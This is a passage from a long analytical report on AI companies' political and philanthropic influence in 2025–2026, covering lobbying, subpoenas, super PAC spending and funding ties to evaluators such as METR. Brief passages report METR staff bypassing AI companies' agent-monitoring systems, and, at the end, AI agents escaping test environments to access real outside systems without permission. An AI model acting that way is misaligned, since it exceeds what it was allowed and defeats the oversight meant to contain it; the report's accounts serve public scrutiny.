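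A company that wants uniform rules should be willing to accept a strict national law to get them, while one that mainly wants fewer rules would prefer a weak national law, or a ban on state laws with nothing in their place. The ten-year ban offered no national safety rules, so those who lobbied for it can't have wanted only uniformity.

### Sacks's accusation and Anthropic's reply

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published an essay comparing AI to a mysterious creature and admitting that he was afraid. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's chief adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

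Amodei answered a week later. He wrote that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense, and that SB 53 exempted smaller companies. Anthropic preferred a national standard to a patchwork of state laws, but it would not support blocking those laws while no such standard existed. He also listed areas where Anthropic and the administration agreed, including energy and winning the race with China.

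Sacks was repeating the old charge that warnings about extinction lead to rules that keep out rivals. SB 53 is poor evidence for it, because the law's main duties apply to Anthropic's largest competitors, which can easily afford to comply, and not to a start-up with $50 million in revenue.

His claim about the frenzy is even weaker. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and many such laws deal with matters like deepfakes that Anthropic seldom campaigns on. Colorado passed its original law, on discrimination by automated systems, in 2024. Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, cites a September 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. That gave legislators who wanted votes enough reason to write bills. Anthropic also made its first large political donation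 in February 2026, four months after the accusation. It had lobbied before then, and its published warnings may have given legislators ideas and confidence, but Sacks did not name any legislator whose mind it had changed.

He had interests of his own. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) quotes a conservative critic who called him "a representative of Big Tech". Anthropic may still profit from fear if customers choose Claude because they think its makers are careful, but that would not make SB 53 a barrier to start-ups.

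### OpenAI's subpoenas

The same month, Nathan Calvin revealed that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home in August with a subpoena from OpenAI. Calvin was the general counsel of Encode, a small nonprofit that had campaigned for both of Wiener's bills. He wrote that OpenAI had demanded his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group The Midas Project, had also received a subpoena. Reporters eventually counted at least seven nonprofits that OpenAI had subpoenaed, all of which had criticised the company or its plan to restructure.

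Kwon said that OpenAI was defending itself against Musk's lawsuit. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and other groups had begun campaigning against the restructuring at about the same time. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them and whether Musk was coordinating them. Subpoenas are a normal way to find out. Calvin answered that Musk did not fund Encode. He said that Encode objected to handing over its messages and that OpenAI did not pursue the matter.

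The explanation fits some of the requests much better than others. OpenAI may reasonably ask whether Musk, who is suing it, is paying its critics. It is harder to see why it would need a nonprofit's correspondence about SB 53, which was unrelated to Musk's claim. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", and added that he might be risking his career by saying so.

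A subpoena can frighten a group with five employees even if the company that sends it never goes back to court, because lawyers are expensive. Calvin and Johnston kept speaking out and used their subpoenas to draw attention to their complaints. It is unknown whether other groups decided to avoid criticizing OpenAI, and they would have little reason to announce it.

### Safety work as an argument against rules

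Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argued in a 2025 paper, *Anti-Regulatory AI*, that companies can also use protective technology to influence the law. Some techniques help a company avoid existing rules. For example, it might train a model on synthetic data and argue that privacy law no longer applies because the data describe no real person. Other practices, such as safety evaluations and alignment techniques, help change what regulators ask for. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) summarise the second argument in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, writing that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI firms.

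The second idea helps explain OpenAI's position on SB 53. OpenAI offered its testing agreement with the federal government as a substitute for California's rules, and did not say that safety testing was unnecessary. The same test can protect the public and also weaken the case for a law. Yew and Judge show how a practice could have this effect, but they do not measure how often officials dropped a rule because of it.

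Tran and her colleagues measured who gives evidence to federal agencies. Agencies considering a rule usually ask the public for written comments. Legal scholars have warned that industry can win this process through "information capture", burying officials in so much technical material that only industry can follow the argument. The team collected 40 federal requests for comment on AI, from ten agencies, that had led to some government response. The requests drew 13,698 comments, and the team kept 2,664 after removing very short ones, duplicates from mass campaigns and unusable attachments. They used language models to extract citations from these comments and checked the results against a sample they had coded by hand.

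The table shows how many sources each group cited compared with businesses, for comments of equal length.

| Who commented | All citations | Research articles only |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Trade groups and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Universities | 2.4 | about 8 |

Businesses submitted more of the comments than any other group, but they cited sources less often than every other kind of organisation and relied mostly on websites. This is nearly the opposite of what information capture predicts. Trade groups cited legal sources at about three times the businesses' rate, so some firms may have left the more demanding research to their trade groups.

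Tran and colleagues had also expected businesses to cite their own work most, but they found no reliable difference between groups. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55% of all self-citations, and ten of the 38 were businesses while 13 were civil society groups. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38% for universities. The researchers treat this last result as a lead for later work, which is sensible because it rests on 117 citations. However, they also write in their discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often, which their figures contradict. Of the research that universities cited, 40% was their own, compared with 16% for businesses.

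The study is good evidence against one channel of influence, but it cannot show which comments officials believed. A company may not need citations if an official already regards it as the authority, and a university paper may depend on industry funding or on access to a company's models. Tran and colleagues limit their conclusion to comments and note that industry has large advantages in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

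### Two networks of election money

In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI helped launch Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. The founders modeled it on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish candidates who wanted strict rules for the industry and reward those who did not.

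Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million to the Leading the Future network in 2025, and Brockman and his wife gave $25 million, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). The network has one arm for Democrats, one for Republicans and a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites a report by The Intercept that the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules, and Leading the Future did not answer The Intercept's questions.

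Leading the Future (2025) said its aim was a national framework for AI and American leadership in the technology. Its advertisements were often less specific. Gold found that its first one for Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, did not mention AI, only investing in American technology to beat China. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns by AI-funded groups. One praised Gober as a "MAGA warrior", while another told voters in Utah that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA".

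Advertisements like these don't present a view of AI, so they can't capture the public's view of it. If they work, it is by showing politicians that a wealthy group will help its allies and hurt its opponents. Critics who feared that AI money would buy public opinion should have looked at its effect on politicians instead.

Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First to support candidates who want more regulation. Anthropic gave the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic wrote that both gifts were for public education and policy work and that Public First Action could not use them to influence any candidate's election. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the network's electoral side.

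The restriction controls where Anthropic's dollars go, but money given for one purpose can free up other money for another. Suppose a group plans to spend $20 million on education and $20 million on elections, and its other donors have given $20 million without conditions. A restricted gift of $20 million would pay for the education, leaving all the unrestricted money for elections. It is unclear how far this happened. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, but the two figures may cover different organisations and dates, so the difference between them doesn't settle the question.

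### Alex Bores and the staff revolt

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. He was a New York state legislator who had written the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety, and he was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Weigel reported in November 2025 that Bores was far behind the leading candidates when the attack began, and that it boosted his campaign.

Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). He lost to Micah Lasher in June. The attack may have caused his defeat, but it is hard to be sure because AI groups spent almost twice as much supporting him as opposing him. Without either network's spending, he might have finished well behind Lasher and drawn little attention outside New York.

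The race had a clearer effect inside OpenAI. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that the company's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him. After the primary, Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future amid strong staff protest. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, also left.

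These employees depended on OpenAI for their salaries, and presumably many held its shares, but they donated to support what one of its leaders was spending money to defeat. That counts against the simple theory that people believe whatever serves their employer's financial interests. However, the biggest donors on a staff are unusual, and they may have thought that regulation would not reduce OpenAI's value. Anthropic's employees donated in line with their chief executive, which could mean that the company shaped their views, that it hired people who already agreed with him, or both.

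### What the money changed

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million in all. When NDTV Profit reported the results, 41 of the 48 candidates it backed had won seats in Congress, and two races were still uncalled. Public First backed 17 candidates, of whom 10 won. These win rates are weak evidence about the groups' influence. A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 40% chance should expect about 41 winners even if its money has no effect.

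Leading the Future mostly chose safe seats in the autumn. Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general election races, and attributed this to the public's growing dislike of AI. The network often lost when it took risks. Together with a closely linked super PAC, it spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

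Not all the winners adopted its views, either. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and publicly backed state AI rules that its funders oppose. McAdams, one of the candidates it helped most, wants federal guardrails.

Race framing also did badly with voters. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist who works with technology companies, said in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) that "'beat China' did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to". In one exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites another finding that 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Exit polls prompt people with an issue, and HR NEWS notes that voters in earlier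 polls did not rank AI among their chief concerns. Still, neither result suggests that the industry had won the public over.

Supporters of regulation also have reason to be cautious about claiming influence. Public First supported Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original AI law, and both won seats in the House. But Democrats gained control of both chambers in the same election, and nobody has separated Public First's contribution from that swing or from local anger about data centres. The change of majority is also enough to explain Trahan's later decision to protect stronger state laws.

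The industry's money may have had its main effect by discouraging legislators from introducing AI bills. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, who thinks the aim was to "intimidate" lawmakers out of taking up AI safety. Blocking a law is also much easier than passing one. Leading the Future's spokesman observed after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats will hold 56 seats. Researchers could test whether fear of a super PAC deterred legislators from sponsoring AI bills by comparing how many they sponsored before and after August 2025, both for members who faced a serious threat of attack and for members from similar districts who did not.

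## 2026: company wealth behind charities, evaluators and journalists

AI companies have made fortunes for their founders, staff and early investors. These people spend some of the money on elections, and they also give to charities that study AI risk, train journalists to write about it or check what the companies do. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside an AI company that tests its models or checks its safety practices. The best known is METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do on their own and whether their developers are on track to lose control of them.

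On 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, the Substack author Kevin Bass (2026) accused METR and several other charities of depending on Anthropic. According to Bass, Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, owns more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock and pays for both METR, which judges Anthropic's safety, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which helps place articles about AI's dangers in outlets such as Time and The Verge. Bass argues that as Anthropic grows, these groups have more to spend on warnings, which make Anthropic's models look powerful and build support for regulation that METR would help to carry out.

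This theory doesn't require anyone to lie, which makes it better than the claim that executives invented the danger. Everyone in the chain could be sincere and still depend financially on Anthropic's success. Bass concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll" and called for a congressional investigation. Protos reported in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* that his post drew nearly five million views, but did not check whether the post was true.

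### The money, link by link

Moskovitz and Tuna invested in Anthropic early. Forbes reported that they moved a stake into an unnamed nonprofit in early 2025. Moskovitz has since said that the shares are "entirely in our foundation". He presumably meant Good Ventures, but its public filings don't prove it. The latest available filing reports assets of $10.1 billion and names hundreds of public stocks, but groups private investments under general headings.

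The value of the stake is an estimate. Forbes thought it was at most 0.8% of Anthropic, which raised money in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion:

0.008 × $965 billion ≈ $7.7 billion

Bass wrote that the stock was worth "more than $7.7 billion", but that figure is a maximum, and the true value could be well below it. Forbes had earlier put the stake at $500 million, which is 0.8% of a company worth $62.5 billion, roughly Anthropic's valuation in early 2025. If Forbes used a later, higher valuation, the stake was a smaller percentage. Anthropic has also issued new shares since then, which reduces the percentage that an unchanged holding represents.

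Bass also said the stock makes up most of what Good Ventures owns. If its other assets have kept their value, even a $7.7 billion stake would be about 44% of the total.

Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* reports that Good Ventures has no staff of its own and works closely with Coefficient Giving, which Moskovitz and Tuna co-founded. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in his annual letter that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, of which more than $200 million came from other donors. Good Ventures therefore supplied roughly four-fifths. Berger has pointed out that the Anthropic shares did not go to Coefficient itself. He is right, but this matters little if the shares belong to the foundation that pays for most of Coefficient's grants.

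Coefficient gave $36 million in November 2025 to Redwood Research, one of two groups that OpenAI brought in to study its agents' attack on Hugging Face, as Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Epoch AI, a research group, lists its larger donations in *Funders*, including $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026 and another $3.3 million earlier that year. Tarbell has received $3.7 million in two direct awards and acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025.

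The link to METR is the weakest, although Bass starts from it. The donors METR names include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, but not Good Ventures or Coefficient. The list ends with "many others", so it doesn't rule them out. Protos' *Amazon’s $190B Anthropic stake has links to SBF* states that both fund METR, but it identifies no grant. METR has, however, received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic.

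| Link | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna put their Anthropic shares in a foundation | Documented | Moskovitz's statement |
| The foundation is Good Ventures | Alleged, probably true | Bass; no filing names Anthropic |
| The shares are worth up to $7.7 billion | Estimated | Forbes' upper limit and the May 2026 valuation |
| Good Ventures pays for most of what Coefficient recommends | Documented | Berger's figures |
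| Coefficient pays for Redwood, Epoch AI and Tarbell | Documented | Grant records and the groups' own statements |
| Good Ventures or Coefficient pays for METR | Alleged | Bass and Protos; METR does not list them |

### How strong is the loop?

If Anthropic's value rises by $100 billion, a 0.8% stake gains $800 million. If Good Ventures spends a tenth of that gain each year and a quarter of the spending goes to AI safety (both invented figures), safety groups get an extra $20 million a year. For the loop to sustain itself, this $20 million would have to add roughly another $100 billion to Anthropic's value. Articles and evaluations may help Anthropic's reputation, but it is very hard to believe they help that much. So Bass is right that Anthropic's growth can enrich its critics and evaluators, but he has given no good reason to think their work causes much of that growth.

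Most of these groups would probably survive if Anthropic failed, although he also predicted that they would be crippled or die. Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety research years before Anthropic existed, including through a 2017 grant to OpenAI. Coefficient expects to give away about $2 billion in 2026. At that rate, the $10.1 billion in Good Ventures' filing would last about five years without any money from Anthropic's shares.

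The dependence could become much greater. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI is turning into a "derivative" of AI companies' valuations. Nan Ransohoff of Stripe estimates that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI will create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If donors give away a tenth of that each year, the total will be nearly $40 billion a year, which Berger compares to four or five Gates Foundations. A crash in AI shares would then shrink the budget for scrutiny just when companies were short of cash and had the most reason to cut corners.

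### What the accused say

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. According to Protos's description of its conflict-of-interest policy, METR has never taken payment for an assessment that identifies a company. Some of its money comes from the British government's AI Security Institute and from a contract with the European AI Office.

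METR does accept a great deal of free use of companies' models, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Its founder, Beth Barnes, gave this access as an example when she wrote in an earlier post, *Quick takes*, that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR's rule on donations was also much looser then than it is now. It was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

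Moskovitz replied that he and Tuna get "no personal benefit" from the shares. But Bass's theory does not require greed. Moskovitz cares about the causes that Good Ventures supports, and it can do more for them if Anthropic thrives.

Berger told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He argued that philanthropy has a natural role because companies shouldn't regulate themselves and governments move too slowly. One of Bass's readers objected that Coefficient's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky has also worked at Anthropic since January 2025. These ties give Coefficient's leaders a reason to think well of Anthropic, though Karnofsky no longer runs Coefficient and nobody has shown that he influences its grants.

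Tarbell says donors do not control its reporting. It refuses corporate money from frontier AI developers and, at least as of March 2026, personal donations from their employees. It still has the clearest problem of the groups Bass named, because one funder could shut down much of it by not renewing a grant.

### Has anyone changed a finding?

Bass gave no example of METR or Tarbell changing a conclusion to please a funder, and no such case appears to be public. METR has published findings that embarrass Anthropic. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. In October METR and Redwood employees ran a similar exercise at OpenAI, with similar results. If METR were protecting Anthropic, it would probably treat OpenAI more harshly, and these two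 exercises show no sign of that.

METR has reassured people about Anthropic too. In October it questioned the methods behind Anthropic's report on its own risks but agreed that the risk was low, as Zvi recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Later that autumn METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and formerly worked at Open Philanthropy, said that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

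Bass's theory can explain all of this, since a verdict of low risk protects Anthropic and a warning about fast progress advertises it. Testing the theory requires findings that Anthropic would clearly want to avoid, such as a judgement that it should not release a finished model. Broken monitoring systems come fairly close, because a company that markets itself as careful has little to gain from news that an outsider bypassed them.

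The public evidence of interference concerns what METR may publish. When METR released the study of research at Anthropic, it said that some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk "were redacted". According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic had removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration of AI R&D. Readers need that analysis to judge how soon AI might improve itself without people. METR's first Frontier Risk Report was similarly limited. The four companies it covered let METR test internal models but could approve which non-public evidence it disclosed, according to a copy of METR's announcement in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

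Anthropic announced better terms in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish assessments without prior approval, apart from limited redactions for matters such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model design. Those exceptions do not obviously include an analysis of research bottlenecks. METR had been working on the study for months, so it may have been covered by older terms.

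Only Anthropic can let METR see Anthropic's internal models, and it would have this power even if Moskovitz had never bought a share. An evaluator that loses a donor can look for another one, but it can't get this access from anyone else. Bass would have had a stronger case if he had started with METR's need for access.

The evidence on Tarbell is thinner. In March 2026 its publication Transformer ran a long article on the conflicts that Anthropic's donors could create. The article quoted people who accuse Coefficient of serving Anthropic and disclosed Transformer's own Coefficient funding. Editors under orders would not have run it, but we can learn little from one article about the stories that nobody proposed. One test would be to compare Tarbell fellows' coverage of Anthropic with that of other reporters at the same outlets.

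### Selection without instructions

Funders can shift a field's consensus just by choosing whom to fund, without pressuring anyone. An effective altruist argued in an essay in early 2026 that Anthropic's wealth could affect AI safety in this way. The effective altruism movement decided that AI safety was important, and some of its members joined AI companies. A few of those companies became enormously valuable, their staff became rich, and the staff will now give to charities they know, including those that monitor their employers. A donor from Anthropic is more likely to see the point of a group whose tests feed into Anthropic's safety policy than of PauseAI, which wants Anthropic to stop.

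Suppose, using invented numbers, that groups that tolerate Anthropic and groups that want to stop it start with equal budgets, but the first grow by 30% a year and the second by 10%. After five years the groups that tolerate Anthropic have 70% of the money, even though nobody has lost a grant or changed their opinion, and a newcomer would conclude that most experts think Anthropic should carry on.

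The essay also argues that a community that funds what it believes in has become captured when the funding weakens a group's capacity to publish findings that threaten the funder, even if the group has none at present. It compares this to a drug company paying the institute that evaluates its drugs, which is a bad arrangement even if the drugs work and the scientists are honest.

This test is useful for detecting danger early, but almost any charity with one dominant donor will fail it, having lost some of that capacity. A group that fails is vulnerable, but money has not necessarily changed its account of AI risk.

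The author made three predictions for the next five years. Wealth from Anthropic shares will supply more than 40% of the money for AI safety charities. Groups that recommend binding limits on AI developers will grow more slowly than other groups. METR's budget will grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless METR finds substantial government or other non-industry money. The author would admit being wrong if more than half the money came from outside the industry and the groups' findings led to binding constraints on Anthropic.

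The first prediction usefully includes numbers, but its funding thresholds overlap. If Anthropic wealth supplied 45% of the money and non-industry donors 55%, the prediction would be both confirmed and refuted. The second prediction has a different problem, because donors might have an honest reason to reject groups that want binding limits, such as thinking their strategy is poor. Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI US, says Coefficient does not fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests", but Coefficient may just think that campaigning for a pause doesn't work. A better test would compare groups with equally good records but different attitudes to Anthropic.

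The third prediction has not started well. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. (Protos turned this into $142 million a year, but donors often spread such commitments over several years.)

Several things could weaken the selection. Governments are spending more on AI safety, and foundations outside effective altruism, such as Hewlett and MacArthur, have started to fund related work. Anthropic's employees also disagree among themselves, and some may give to its critics. But one reader of the essay argued that the selection begins when Anthropic hires, since people who think the company should not exist seldom apply.

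### The founders' pledges

Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* calculates what this might mean from Forbes' estimate that each founder holds about 1.8% of the company. At the February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, each pledge was worth roughly $5.4 billion and all seven nearly $38 billion. At $965 billion the seven pledges come to about $97 billion:

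7 × 0.8 × 0.018 × $965 billion ≈ $97 billion

This is more than twelve times the most that Moskovitz's stake could be worth. If the founders keep their promise, Bass's worry will apply much more strongly to them than to Moskovitz, because they run the company. However, much of the money may go to causes unrelated to judging AI, such as malaria. Philanthropy experts told Transformer that the very rich often give little in their first years of wealth, although two of the experts expected Anthropic's people to follow through.

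Anthropic matches its employees' gifts to charity, and for some early staff the match was three to one. At that rate, if an employee with 100 shares gives away 50, the company adds 150, so the charities hold 200 shares and she holds 50. Her gift reduces her personal motive to protect the company, but it can leave her with a stronger unselfish one, because the causes she cares about now hold four times as many shares as she does.

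Karnofsky has acknowledged part of the problem. He led the work on the February 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy, which requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. He also wrote that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might do the reviewing. In March 2026 the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from AI companies' employees, according to Transformer, and Epoch AI accepted money from the companies themselves.

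METR's ban on such gifts may have a gap. METR receives money from the pooled funds of Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, and Transformer expects Anthropic's employees to give through Longview. If an employee gives to a pooled fund and its managers choose to fund METR, the employee has arguably not directed the gift. To close the gap, METR and Longview would have to keep the employees' money separate from the rest.

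### Staff who own shares in what they judge

Some Anthropic employees who judge the risks of the company's models also own shares in it. In a public discussion, a critic asked one of them, who works on Claude's character, why he felt comfortable taking shares. The critic thought that anyone in such a job should make sure they don't stand to lose a fortune if they find a model unsafe.

The employee agreed that the conflict was real. He decided to accept the shares for now and keep thinking about it. The shares would let him give more to charity, but he also wanted security, freedom to choose later jobs and money for his family. He noted that employees without shares can still be biased, because they may not want to risk their salaries by making trouble.

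A colleague was much less worried. He had made a binding pledge to give half his shares to charity and said that, as far as he could tell, their price had never affected what he argued for at work. He thought that friends and colleagues distorted people's judgement far more, and that even the choice to live in Berkeley or San Francisco mattered at least ten times as much. He also thought that giving up his own shares wouldn't help, because his colleagues' much larger holdings would go to the same sort of causes.

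Others correctly replied that people can't observe all their own motives, and he conceded this. His point about friends is probably right too, but it is a reason to address both biases, and refusing shares is much easier than changing a person's friends.

The conflict of interest is far greater for the people who make the final decisions. Suppose delaying a release would cut Anthropic's value by 5%. An evaluator with $5 million in shares would lose $250,000. A founder with 1.8% of a $965 billion company would lose about $870 million. Even if the founder gave away 80% of that stake, he would lose $174 million and his charities would receive nearly $700 million less.

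Anthropic could pay its safety staff entirely in cash. Replacing the full value of their shares would be expensive, and replacing less would give talented researchers another reason to work on making models more capable instead. An employee who argues for a delay may also be more persuasive if her colleagues know she holds shares and will lose money too.

### Anthropic and effective altruism

Outsiders can take a connection into account only if they know about it. When Wired asked Daniela Amodei about effective altruism, she said she was no expert on it, did not identify with the term and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that effective altruism was not a theme of the organisation.

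Members of the movement were startled. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities, and Askell was the 67th. Another co-founder, Ben Mann, wrote a 2019 blog post called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had considerable power over the company, then had three members, one of whom ran the Centre for Effective Altruism. In early 2026 nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

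Defenders answered that people are free to drop a label, that journalists pick the most awkward quotation from a long interview, and that many of Anthropic's fiercest opponents are also effective altruists. An Anthropic employee who calls himself an effective altruist said he would not have made the quoted remarks and thought that, read alone, they gave a "pretty misleading picture" of the company. So the charge of understatement holds, at least for these two remarks, but this does not show that the movement controls Anthropic or that Anthropic controls the movement.

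Anthropic had a commercial reason to distance itself from effective altruism after Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud, and later a political one. By the autumn of 2026 the White House was attacking effective altruism, and a former official was circulating a 2010 blog post by Dario Amodei on how to compare the deaths of infants and adults. Anthropic's evasive answers gave such critics even more material than an honest account of its ties would have, because they could now say that the company was hiding something.

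### The Public Benefit Fund and the OpenAI Foundation

On 18 October 2026 Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, if its stockholders approve. An Associated Press story on Boston 25 News reports that the fund might make large gifts to nonprofits or distribute money to "specific populations", and that Anthropic gave AI's effects on jobs as an example of what the fund might work on. The fund is comparable to the OpenAI Foundation, which got its 26% of OpenAI in the 2025 restructuring.

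| | Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the company | 5%, subject to approval | 26% |
| Worth for every $1 trillion of company value | $50 billion | $260 billion |
| Who decides | Anthropic owns the fund and has yet to explain its governance | The foundation's board, which overlaps heavily with the company's |
| Power over the company | None announced | Appoints the company's directors |
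| What it may not do | Lobbying and political giving | As a charity, it may not back candidates |

*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Bradley Olson, 2026) estimates that the fund would be worth $100 billion if Anthropic lists at $2 trillion, and that the foundation's stake in OpenAI is worth about $130 billion. The second estimate is probably too low, because it implies that OpenAI is still worth $500 billion, its valuation at the time of the restructuring.

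Anthropic chose a limited liability company for its fund, as Mark Zuckerberg did for his philanthropy. Unlike a private foundation, such a company doesn't have to pay out 5% of its assets each year, and it can disclose less. But Anthropic gets a tax deduction only when shares reach a public charity. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, said in a Boston 25 News story that the announcement was closer to a statement of intent than to a gift. Gary Marcus accused Anthropic of courting public favour while keeping control and resisting disclosure.

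If Anthropic controls the fund, the company will choose who gets the money, which is a more direct form of influence than anything Bass described. The ban on political giving keeps the fund out of elections but allows it to support universities, think tanks and safety groups that legislators consult. METR's and Tarbell's own rules would require them to refuse its grants, while other groups will have to decide whether to accept them.

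### Remedies and what they cost

Good Ventures could sell its Anthropic shares. This would remove the link Bass complained about, since its grants would no longer depend on Anthropic's share price. But if it had sold the stake for $500 million in early 2025, it would have given up as much as $7.2 billion for its causes by May 2026. Buyers for a large block of private shares are also hard to find, though the planned listing would help. Founders who sold would lose votes in the company, possibly to shareholders who care less about safety.

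A blind pool would separate donors from the groups they support. Donors would pay in, independent managers would choose the grants, and neither donors nor recipients would know whose money went where. Donors could not use their own knowledge to choose grants, and Anthropic's staff have considerable knowledge. The managers would become very powerful, and if they came from the same circle they might make the same choices. Everyone would still know that the pool grew when AI shares rose.

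Public money would help evaluators most. Government institutes exist in America, Britain and several other countries, but Berger says they have struggled to keep staff. Governments also have their own reasons to please AI companies, including the race with China, and a new administration can close an institute its predecessor opened. A levy on AI companies would at least provide steady funding. American national banks already pay fees that support their federal supervisor, regardless of its findings. But Congress would have to pass the levy despite opposition from a well-funded super PAC.

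Disclosure is the easiest remedy and could start at once. Good Ventures could state how much of Anthropic it owns. METR could publish the amounts donors give as well as their names, as Epoch AI does for gifts of $70,000 or more, and it could list every passage a company made it remove, with the reason. Some donors would object to the loss of privacy, and opponents would use the figures to dismiss any finding they disliked. Disclosure would not remove the conflict of interest, but it would have quickly settled whether Good Ventures funds METR.

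## July to December 2026: companies ask for a slower pace

Between July and October 2026, the public learned that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had repeatedly accessed other people's computer systems without permission. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for slower development. Companies had also warned about their own products in 2023, but now they had real accidents to explain and held most of the evidence.

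### Who told the public, and when

The incidents followed a similar pattern. A company ran agents in a test or training environment that was less isolated than it believed, and the agents attacked or probed real systems outside it. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* notes that none of these lapses caused mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage.

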